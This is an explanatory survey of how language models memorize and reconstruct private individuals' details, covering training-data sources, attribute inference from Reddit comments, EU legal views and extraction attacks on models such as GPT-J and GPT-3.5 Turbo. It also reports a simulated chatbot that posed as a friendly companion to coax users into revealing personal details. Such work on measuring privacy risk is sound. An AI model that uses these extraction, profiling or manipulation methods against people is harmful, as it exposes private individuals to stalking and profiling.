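# How faithfully language models can reconstruct private individuals from training data

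## What it means for a model to reconstruct a private person

Developers train large language models to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing, much of it copied from the public web. Many people who never sought publicity appear in that collection as authors of comments and blogs, as entries in staff lists, or as the subjects of other people's posts. A private individual is someone with no encyclopedia entry and no wide press coverage, though they may well have written things online. A model reconstructs such a person when it produces something true and specific about them that the user did not supply, such as a former employer, their view on a disputed question, or a paragraph in their writing style.

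Reconstruction is hard to measure because a model can get a fact about a private person right in several ways, some of which don't require it to have retained anything about that person.

### How a fact about someone becomes a probability

*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", its example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, software picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer string. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

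The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(answer | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

If a phone number has eight digits and each digit is one token, a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 will produce the whole number about 43% of the time. A model with no information gives each digit a probability of about 0.1 and has a one in a hundred million chance of producing the number.

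These probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training software then compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, to make the real token more likely in that context. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

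If a web page gives someone's name and home town, training on that page makes the town slightly more probable after the name, but doesn't store a record under that name. The effect may not survive later corrections to the weights. When information specific to particular training text does stay in the weights, researchers call it memorization. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights alone, without web search or documents in the prompt. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and decline some requests, so a refusal to talk about a person is weak evidence that the weights contain nothing about them.

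### How private people get into the data

Developers of commercial models mostly keep their training data secret. Open models draw mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the whole archive at over 300 billion. Blog hosts are among the archive's most frequent domains. It leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes the archive's main crawl engineer as saying that its share of all web addresses is "very, very small". Whether the archive includes a particular page about a person is therefore partly luck.

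Scraping is one of several sources of training data. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) also lists content that developers license from sites such as Reddit, data they get from brokers, and their users' conversations with chatbots, which six major American developers use for retraining by default.

Training data often contains personal information that the person it describes did not put there. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images that its curators gathered through Common Crawl. The auditors downloaded a random thousandth of it and searched the text inside the images for words like "resume" and "cover letter". Of the 3,634 downloaded images that matched, 805 showed a legible document that was not an obvious fake. For 168 of those, the auditors found a LinkedIn profile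 or news item that agreed with the résumé on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year. By extrapolation, the full dataset contains at least 136,000 résumés of identifiable people. Most of the 168 gave a phone number, an email address and a physical address, and some gave details of third parties, including referees' contact information and children's dates of birth. CommonPool is used to train image-and-text models rather than chatbots, but data reaches both in much the same way, from website to archive to dataset to model.

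For plain text, the available counts cover contact details, because software can search for their fixed formats. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) estimated that C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl with 365 million documents, contains 7.6 million email addresses, or about one for every 48 documents. Its phone number estimates seem less reliable. It estimated 38 million phone numbers in the Pile, a public training corpus, after a hand check of 100 matches in which 65% looked genuine. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) checked the same detector on the same corpus and found that almost none of its phone matches were real. Using a stricter detector, it estimated about 278,000 phone numbers, less than a hundredth of the earlier figure. The two papers' estimates for email addresses in the Pile are much closer, at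 19.8 million and 12.6 million respectively.

Developers filter some personal information out of training data. For FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, they masked email addresses and public IP addresses, but *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that names and phone numbers may remain. Filters and counts that rely on pattern matching also miss personal details written in ordinary prose, such as a blog post describing a neighbour's divorce.

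### Four people, more and less private

Privacy in this sense comes in degrees, which four invented people can illustrate.

- Bram has never appeared online, under his own name or any other.
- Celeste has one entry in a phone directory. Pages like hers do reach training data: Elazar and colleagues found a cluster of near-identical pages in C4 from a reverse phone-lookup site, each for a single number.
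- Quillfern is the username of someone who has posted thousands of comments on public forums over a decade, on gardening, local politics and a chronic illness, and has never given a legal name.
- Aino is a linguist at a Finnish university. She has a staff page, two dozen papers and several conference biographies, and no newspaper has ever written about her.

The roughly 48,000 celebrities on a list that Hong and colleagues used are at the public end of the scale. All of them have Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages, and the names of 45,829 appeared in the captions and images of that one-thousandth sample.

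How exposed a person is depends not only on how much text there is about them, but also on how firmly that text is tied to an identifier that a user could type in. There is far more text by Quillfern than about Aino, but none of it leads to a legal name unless someone makes the connection. Hong and colleagues take up a related idea from legal scholarship called "practical obscurity", which holds that people can have some protection even when information about them is open to anyone, because it is scattered and hard to find. A model that ties the scattered pieces to one name removes that protection.

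### Facts, style and beliefs

A model can get three different things right about a person, and researchers need a separate ground truth (an independently known answer) to score each one.

*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports difficulties in checking even facts, which look easiest because a researcher can consult a document or ask the person. People share names, so a true statement may be about somebody else. A person may hold two jobs or speak three languages, so a question can have several correct answers. People also move house, so an answer that was right in 2019 may be wrong now. Some statements can't be checked at all, like the paper's example that Anna's father was a good cook.

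For style, the ground truth is writing that the person certainly produced and that the model has not already seen, since otherwise a good imitation might be a copy. The researcher also needs comparable writing by other people, because a fluent comment about tomato blight will resemble anyone's comments on the subject, including Quillfern's.

Beliefs are the hardest to establish. Ideally, a researcher would have the person's own answer, from a known date, to the same question the model is asked. Old posts are an unreliable substitute because people write for an audience and change their minds. Aino could fill in a questionnaire, but a researcher can't send one to Quillfern without first finding a way to reach the person behind the name. Until then, a study can only test whether the model predicts what Quillfern posts.

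### Four ways of being right

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where Aino lives. It answers "Helsinki", and that is correct.

The answer may come from a memorized record. Aino's conference biography names the city, several programme pages repeat it, and training on those pages made the model likely to produce "Helsinki" after her name.

The model may also infer the answer from a cue, which is information in the prompt that gives away part of the answer. If the user mentions that Aino works in Finland and takes the metro to the office, the model can infer that Aino works in the Helsinki area, because Finland's only metro is there. It would give the same answer about Bram or an invented name. The name itself can also be a cue. When Staufer and colleagues had GPT-4o predict volunteers' personal traits, it was right 50.3% of the time for those who thought their name revealed their national or cultural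 background, and 28.4% for the rest. The problem is especially bad for email addresses. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) tested whether models link names to addresses in the emails of the energy company Enron. It excluded addresses on the company's own domain because they followed a first-name, last-name pattern, so a model could assemble one without having memorized it.

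A base-rate guess needs even less information about the person. If a user asks which Finnish city Aino lives in and the model names the largest, it will be right for every Finn who lives there. Such guesses work better when there are fewer possible answers. They are often right about handedness but rarely about birthdays, and Staufer and colleagues put the chance of guessing a full date of birth at under 1 in 35,000. A correct date is therefore much better evidence of a record than a correct native language.

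A model may also give a person's email address because the address is in its prompt. The user may have pasted in an email with the address in the signature, or the chatbot may have searched the web and read the person's staff page. Text in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. Ruling this out can take work. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), a study of leaks from chatbots that retrieve documents, scanned all 1.8 million lines of the file behind its document index for the contact details it was testing for. It found none. The 65 strings that looked like email addresses were things like "folding@home", and most of the 14 that looked like phone numbers were book identifiers.

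A model can also combine these mechanisms. It might have memorized which institute employs Aino and, separately, that the institute is in Helsinki, then inferred that she lives there without any training text saying so. Staufer and colleagues treat combining indirect identifiers in this way as a separate mechanism. They also point out that the output alone isn't enough to tell the mechanisms apart, so researchers need controls, such as asking the same question about invented names.

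The distinction matters in practice because deleting Aino's biography from the training data could stop a model from recalling it, but not from making inferences based on the metro. A model can also guess correctly about Bram, who is in no training set.

### True details and invented ones

So far the answer has been correct. Ask a model for everything about Aino and it may well return a page of statements, some true and some made up, in the same confident tone. Two numbers describe such a page:

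precision = true statements produced ÷ all statements produced

recall = known facts produced ÷ all known facts

Suppose a researcher has a checked list of 20 facts about Aino. One model makes four statements, all true and on the list, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.2. Another makes 40 statements, of which ten are true and match ten different facts on the list. Its recall is higher, at 0.5, but its precision is only 0.25, and a reader who doesn't know Aino can't tell which ten statements are true. Recall alone is also easy to inflate, since a model can name Aino's city by listing every city in Finland.

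There are reasons to expect low precision for private people in particular. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, used his own case in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 he asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper derives a lower bound on such errors:

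err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of a model's outputs that are false, and err_c is the same model's error rate when it is used to classify statements as true or false, on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible false ones, which is 1/364 for birthdays. δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. If a model has learned nothing about a set of birthdays, err_c approaches one half and err approaches 1. From a related argument they conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Celeste's directory entry is also a fact that appears only once in the training data.

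The bound doesn't apply when a model answers "I don't know". Most benchmarks discourage that answer because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. A privacy study that counts only the true facts a model produces has the same flaw, and will overestimate how much a model has learned if it always guesses. Staufer and colleagues argue that a false claim also harms a person once it is publicly attached to their name.

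## Who might reconstruct a person, and with what access

How much harm a model's answer can do depends on who is asking and what they already know. Security researchers set out their assumptions about both in a threat model, which for reconstruction involves four choices. The table applies these choices to an employer who wants to know which employee wrote an anonymous review of the company, and to a stalker who has a name and wants an address.

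| Choice | Options | Employer with an anonymous review | Stalker with a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they hold | A name, an unsigned text, a partial record or a list of candidates | The review, a list of 40 staff and some emails by each | A full name and a former home town |
| Their access to the model | Chat, token probabilities, weights or fine-tuning | Chat | Chat, or the weights of a model they have downloaded |
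| What they want | A fact, an identity, an impersonation or proof that data was used | An identity | One fact |
| What they could learn without the model | Anything from nothing to the full answer | Whatever they notice by comparing the texts themselves | Whatever a search engine or a mutual acquaintance gives away |

In an ordinary chat, a user sees only the text that gets past the developer's refusals and filters. Some services also return token probabilities, which a tester can use to calculate how likely a model is to produce a given phone number, even if the number never appears in an answer. Anyone who downloads the weights can make the same calculation without the developer's filters. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on text of their choice, such as the emails of someone they want to impersonate. The access an attack needs depends partly on its target. *Beyond Data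 Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks, reports that most attempts to extract pretraining data use only the model's answers, whereas attempts to recover fine-tuning data often assume that both the original and the fine-tuned weights are public.

An employer might give a model writing samples from 40 employees and ask which of them wrote an anonymous review. To measure how often this would work, a researcher would collect texts by known authors, hide the names and count how often the model picks the right person out of 40. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The test should also include reviews by people who aren't on the list, since a former employee may have written the one the employer is asking about, and count how often the model names an innocent employee. Whether the model saw the employees' writing in training makes little difference, because the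 employer supplies the samples.

To test what a stalker could learn, a researcher would give the model little more than a name and ask for one specific fact. Average recall over 20 facts would be a poor measure, because a correct address is just as dangerous when the other 19 answers, about things like education and hobbies, are wrong. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that gives the right address in 2% of its answers has an 87% chance of giving it at least once in 100 independent answers. The stalker would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones, and might go to a stranger's home by mistake.

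Some harm involves no adversary. For example, a landlord might type an applicant's name into a chatbot out of curiosity and get an answer that mentions an old illness. A test of this case should use the plain questions people ask, once or twice each, without trying to get around refusals. It should also count false statements, because the landlord has no reason to doubt them.

### Working out traits from a text

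In the employer's case, the information about the person is in the prompt. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this kind of risk. In one of its examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. Working out a trait from such clues is called attribute inference.

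For the main experiment, the researchers took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, posted from 2012 to early 2016 in forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They read the comments and labelled as many of eight attributes as they could: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it had been to work out. They could see which forum a comment came from and, for the hardest labels, search the web. Nine models then received the comments without the forum names and made three guesses at each attribute.

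GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were at least quite certain of, and for 95.2% of them at least one of its three guesses matched. Its first guess matched 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% of those for location and 62.5% of those for income. Location is a better test than sex because it has far more possible answers. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family scored 51% overall and the largest 66%.

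The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, because nobody asked the Reddit users for the correct answers. It also excludes attributes the human reader couldn't work out. The 1,066 labels cover an average of about two of the eight attributes per profile, so GPT-4's chance of working out a random commenter's income is probably much lower than 62.5%.

Removing the obvious clues gave the writers only limited protection. The researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymization tool that blanked out places, names, dates and numbers, and GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right. Accuracy on the easiest labels, which the writers had more or less stated outright, fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the hardest labels it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, but there were just 13 of these, so the difference is a single answer.

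Since the comments were old and public, GPT-4 might have memorized them. To check, the researchers gave several of the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and compared the continuations with the real ones. The few close matches were mostly text such as well-known jokes and website addresses. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, though a model could still have retained something vaguer about a user. GPT-4 also scored 73.7% on 525 synthetic examples about invented people, which is better evidence against memorization because no training set contains facts about them.

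Attribute inference works even on Bram once someone pastes one of Bram's letters into a chatbot. The model only has to have learned general knowledge in training, such as where drivers make hook turns.

An adversary who runs the chatbot can also prompt users to reveal clues about themselves. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that posed as a friendly companion while steering the conversation towards the user's location, age and sex. It guessed these correctly 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations. The users were also bots, instructed not to reveal the answers, so it is unclear how well this would work on people.

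GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models are probably better at this. Du and colleagues treat automated profiling as a privacy threat separate from leaks of training data. Researchers have also moved from using models to infer authors' traits to using them to identify the authors. Traits alone can help identify someone. Staab and colleagues cite earlier research that found a few attributes, such as location, sex and date of birth, are enough to single out half the US population. But their own test accepted any age within five years of the correct one, and an approximate age is much less identifying than a date of birth.

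### What a model adds to a search engine

The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the risk in the Reddit experiment isn't unique to language models, since people could already profile strangers from their posts and models just do it faster.

Speed affects who gets profiled. Staab and colleagues took roughly 112 hours to label the Reddit profiles in their study, or 13 minutes each. They estimate that one person running GPT-4 could do the same work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. A stalker with a single target would spend the 13 minutes anyway, so the model changes little for that victim. It makes much more difference to someone who wants to sort 100,000 forum users by income or health.

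When the user has only a name, the comparison is with a search engine:

marginal gain = success rate with both the model and a search engine − success rate with the search engine alone

For Celeste, a model probably adds almost nothing to what a search engine provides. A search engine can show her directory entry, so the user can check that it describes the right Celeste. A model is more likely to add something if the page has disappeared since training, or if the facts are scattered over many pages that no single query would bring together. To measure the gain, a researcher could give two groups of people the same names and the same amount of time, and let only one group use the model. If the model has web search, a third group should use the model with search switched off, to show how much of the gain comes from the weights.

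### Whether public information can leak

Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is the usual reply to the argument that a model can't leak what a crawler copied from a page that was public at the time. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the norms of the setting it came from, and secrecy is only one such norm. A description of a flow must specify five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it to the recipient.

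Suppose Quillfern describes a chronic illness on a patients' forum to get advice, and a model later repeats this to a recruiter. The person and the type of information are the same, but the sender and the recipient have changed. The terms have also changed, because the recruiter isn't there to give advice. But a model breaks no norm by telling a student where Aino's office is, since the university put the address on her staff page for that purpose.

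Quillfern could reasonably rely on most recruiters not knowing where to look, though a sceptic can fairly object that those who did know could always read the forum. The theory has a bigger drawback: someone has to decide what the norms are before anyone can count violations. People disagree about the norms, so two researchers could score the same answers differently.

European regulators also hold that making data public doesn't permit every use of it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats public availability as one factor in what people can reasonably expect, alongside whether they know that the data is online. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data, such as health data, that a person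 has "manifestly" made public, but the opinion repeats earlier guidance that being publicly accessible isn't enough to qualify.

### Whether a model contains personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If a model counts as anonymous, its developer can store and share it without complying with the GDPR. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

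The board answered that authorities should decide case by case, and set two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, "intentionally or not". Authorities have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher tests than one that only a company's own staff can use.

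Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a model that reliably reveals Aino's details fails the test even if its average leak rate is low. The opinion doesn't quantify "insignificant", and it treats resistance to one kind of attack as evidence about that attack only. The test also doesn't protect people who aren't in the training data. A model that infers Bram's city from a letter could still count as anonymous, though the GDPR may apply to whoever pasted the letter in.

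Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had taken a very different view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), arguing that language models store no personal data. On that view, people can demand access, correction or deletion only for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the model later.

The HmbBfDI argues that a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which carry no information about anyone, and that the weights hold only learned relationships between such fragments. This argument seems weak to me, since a text file also breaks a name into pieces that mean nothing alone. The test should be whether someone can get the name and the facts back out together. The HmbBfDI also rejects a comparison with encryption because no key restores all the training data, but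 recovering a single line can be enough to harm someone.

Its other main argument is that extraction usually takes a targeted attack, which requires expertise and may be illegal, and that confirming the result requires the training data. This could take disproportionate effort, in which case EU case law wouldn't count it as a realistic way to identify someone. Tests can check at least part of this claim by measuring how much effort extraction takes. But whether an adversary needs the training data depends on their goal. Someone who wants to prove that a model memorized an address has to find it in the training data, while a stalker can check the address by going there.

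Others have taken positions between these two or close to Hamburg's. The law firm VISCHER (2024) regards the prompt as the means of identification, so the answer depends on how likely people are to use such a prompt in a given application. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a think-tank paper mainly about American law, Stout (2026) argues that harm arises from what a model outputs and how people use it, and that models are unlikely to repeat one-off details about private individuals. But Stout concedes that word-for-word copying is "neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy risk", since a model can disclose a fact in a paraphrase.

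France's authority, the CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The CNIL asks developers who train on personal data to document whether the GDPR applies to their model, and in most cases to attack the model themselves, starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. In one example, a hospital trains a model on web text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports, and simple prompts extract personal data from the web text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as exposed, or try harder attacks to find out. A developer can also build filters and access limits around a model that isn't anonymous. Use of the resulting chatbot may then fall outside the GDPR, but only if attacks on the whole system show that the remaining likelihood of extraction is insignificant.

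Running such attacks takes specialist skills. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced that the CNIL, the French cybersecurity agency and two other public partners would build a shared software library for these attacks. Companies had struggled to use the existing methods, which were scattered across academic papers and often needed a lot of development work. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the library, asked whether they could give the library access to a model's internal values and supply "shadow models", which a tester trains on known data as stand-ins for comparison. Few outsiders could get that much access to a commercial model, so an audit may find leaks that a stalker using the chat window would not.

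CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, according to *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026). *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* (Data Governance Signal) reports that about thirty companies tried it before release. The software connects to a model, sets up a dataset, runs the attacks, calculates risk measures and generates a report. Its makers warn that a clean result doesn't rule out leaks.

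## Extracting personal details word for word

Audit tools like PANAME need a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. Under the simplest rule, a model has memorized a passage if someone can get it to output that passage word for word.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of memorized text. Text is extractable if an adversary who can't see the training set can find a prompt that makes the model output it. It is discoverable if the model outputs it when given the exact words that preceded it in the training data. Extractable text is what a stalker could get, but researchers more often measure discoverable text because they can run that test on any document they know to be in the training data.

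### The standard test

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give an invented example. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", a tester types "My phone number is" and checks whether the model's most likely continuation is the same number. A typical version of the test works like this:

1. Take a stretch of 100 tokens from a training document.
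2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix.
3. Have it generate 50 more, always picking the most likely next token (greedy decoding).
4. Count a success only if all 50 match the true continuation, called the suffix.

Fifty tokens is about 25 words of English. Nasr and colleagues chose that length after comparing the training data with later news articles. Apart from quotations, the longest overlap was 25 tokens, so they doubled it to be safe. A match of 50 tokens is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. Phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter, so lucky guesses are a bigger problem in tests of personal details.

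### Repeated attempts

Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, but most chatbots sample from the model's probabilities, and users can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard test, which uses greedy decoding, can miss text that sampling would extract. In one case, Pythia 12B, an open research model, got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right under greedy decoding. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so it produced a different token and never returned to the correct text. With sampling, the same model produces the whole suffix in 16.2% of attempts.

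Suppose one sample succeeds with probability q. The chance that n independent samples all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.001, then 1,000 samples will include at least one success about 63% of the time. To reach a chosen probability p, an adversary needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

samples, which for p = 0.9 comes to about 2,300. Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n samples produce it at least once with probability p or more.

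A tester can calculate q from the token probabilities given by a single pass through the model, without generating all those samples. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut against 1,000 generated samples for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed. Later work using the measure includes *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a privacy-auditing framework, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which adapts it to models that don't have to write from left to right.

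Extraction rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With sampling and no practical limit on attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. But the greedy figure can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. If an example counts only when n samples have a 99.9% chance of producing it, the rate for Pythia 2.8B stays below 1.3% until n passes 169.

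With enough attempts, a model might also produce a suffix by luck. To check, the researchers ran the test on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that Pythia had not trained on. For 0.3% of these emails, the model had at least a 90% chance of producing the suffix within 500,000 samples, compared with 4.4% of the Enron examples. Spam differs from office email, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than tenfold.

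### From GPT-2 to production models

The early evidence came from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2 and ranked them by signs of memorization, such as GPT-2 predicting the text far better than a file-compression program could. They checked 1,800 of the passages, using web searches and OpenAI's help, and found that 604 contained memorized text. Of these, 46 were non-news passages that named individuals, and 32 gave contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. In one case, GPT-2 output the usernames of six people from a chat that appeared in a single training document.

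Some of the memorized text was no longer on the web pages it came from. Memorized text could also end up in a false statement. For example, GPT-2 wrote a news article about a real murder and named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer.

The 2022 paper by Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, could complete at least 1% of the Pile. Within the same model family, each tenfold increase in size added about 19 percentage points to the share of test passages a model completed. Passages were easier to extract when they occurred more often in the training data or when the model was given a longer prefix. GPT-J completed 33% of test passages from 50 tokens and 65% from 450. *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, also found that longer prompts and larger models mostly increase memorization, though its largest encoder-decoder model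 memorized less than a smaller one.

These percentages are far above 1% because the researchers filled the test set with repeated passages. To check that the models weren't just good at predicting text, they also tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly things such as number sequences and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the Pile, completed 40%.

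Nasr and colleagues then compared discoverable and extractable text. In their sample, GPT-J completed 5,010 passages when given the true prefix. The researchers also prompted it hundreds of millions of times with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, as an adversary without the training data might. These prompts recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 passages (36%), along with 618 that the prefix test had missed.

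They also attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Ordinary prompts produced almost no training text, but a prompt that disrupted the model's chat training recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained personal details that also appeared in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The attack didn't work on any other production model they tried.

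OpenAI has replaced that model several times, so the result is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Later open models still complete personal details from web pages. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the 200 tokens that preceded an email address, phone number or Twitter handle on web pages in the Pile. GPT-J completed 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. Two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, completed 388 and 285. Neither company has confirmed that it trained on these pages, but a model is very unlikely to guess hundreds of full phone numbers.

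### Counting real addresses

Much of the text in these experiments is harmless, such as software licences. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, focus on personal details and classify attacks by what the adversary already has:

- In extraction, the adversary has no training text and collects any personal details the model outputs.
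- In reconstruction, the adversary has a sentence with a detail blanked out, such as "John Doe lives in [MASK], England", and tries to fill the gap.
- In inference, the adversary also has a list of candidates, such as London and Liverpool, and uses the model to choose between them.

Here "reconstruction" and "inference" have narrower meanings than usual. Reconstruction means producing a personal detail without a list of candidates, and inference means picking it from a list. A success rate therefore depends on which task was tested, since picking the right city from two options is much easier than producing it without any.

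Lukas and colleagues tested all three attacks on versions of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. They trained some versions with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model, but these still leaked about 3% of the personal details. The method is weaker when the same detail appears in many records, as when an address circulates among colleagues.

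Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, ran a larger extraction test on seven open models, all trained on the Pile. Their simplest prompt was an email header with lines like "From:" and "Subject:" left blank. They prompted each model 5,000 times in each of three runs and searched the outputs for anything formatted like an email address or phone number. They counted a string as verified only if it matched one of the 86,689 addresses or 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original Enron emails and the Pile's copy of them.

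GPT-J produced an average of 374 distinct verified email addresses per run, only 7.5% of the 4,963 distinct address-like strings it wrote. The verified share was even lower for GPT-Neo 1.3B when the prompts were sentences asking for contact details, such as an invitation to send an email to some address. It wrote 1,632 distinct address-like strings, of which 27 were verified, so counting every well-formed string would have overstated the leak about sixtyfold.

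Prompting GPT-J with twelve words from a real Enron email yielded 413 verified addresses, only slightly more than the blank header did. The email text helped more with phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180.

Verification shows that an email address is real, but not that the model memorized it, since a model can construct some addresses from Enron's naming pattern. Makhlouf and colleagues count these as leaks because the model reveals a real person's address either way. The phone numbers are better evidence of memorization.

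### One person's risk

Over all 63 runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1,843 of the 86,689 addresses, or 2.1%. This doesn't mean that each person in the emails faced a 2.1% risk. Of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, the models produced three, or about one in 600. Of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times, they produced 1,191, or more than one in four. (Frequent addresses may differ in other ways, such as sitting in signatures beside a name, so isolating the effect of repetition takes controlled training runs.)

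Even within such a group, an average doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If a model leaks 1% of 10,000 people's phone numbers, each person may face a 1% risk, or the model may reveal the same 100 numbers every time and never the rest. The average also depends on which passages the researchers sampled. It was 1% for the Pile and 33% for a test set full of repeated passages. For Aino, a more useful figure would be q for her own phone number, measured with prompts that someone looking for her might type.

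The blank-header attack also doesn't start from a name. It produces many addresses, and someone looking for Aino's would find it only if it were among them and recognizable as hers.

### Starting from a name

In a targeted attack, the attacker asks the model for one person's details. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested this on models fine-tuned on medical and legal conversations. They took real questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented users, and added exchanges in which the assistant used the person's details, for example to draft an email to a doctor. Because the details were invented, the models could not have memorized them before fine-tuning.

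The adversary knew a person's name and could see token probabilities, but had no access to the weights. The researchers used a search method that explored many possible answers and ranked the most likely ones. For city and date of birth, it also lowered the scores of answers that were likely for any name, such as a common city. They counted an attack as successful if the correct answer was among the top 50.

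The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B on the medical data, before and after fine-tuning.

| What the adversary had | Detail | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Email address | 7.88% | 15.85% |
| Name | City | 11.08% | 15.74% |
| Name | Date of birth | 0% | 0.19% |
| Name and the conversation with personal details removed | City | 8.03% | 22.63% |
| Name and the conversation with personal details removed | Date of birth | 0% | 2.56% |

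A model that had never seen the data could therefore have guessed about half of the email addresses extracted, presumably because they resembled the names. Fifty guesses is also generous. With five, the success rate for email addresses was 4.64% after fine-tuning and 2.54% before.

Prompts containing a patient's own conversation recovered more cities than prompts with less information about the patient, but mostly because they matched the format of the training data rather than because they described the patient's illness. A prompt with the patient's name and a generic passage in the style of the dataset recovered almost as many cities (22.30%).

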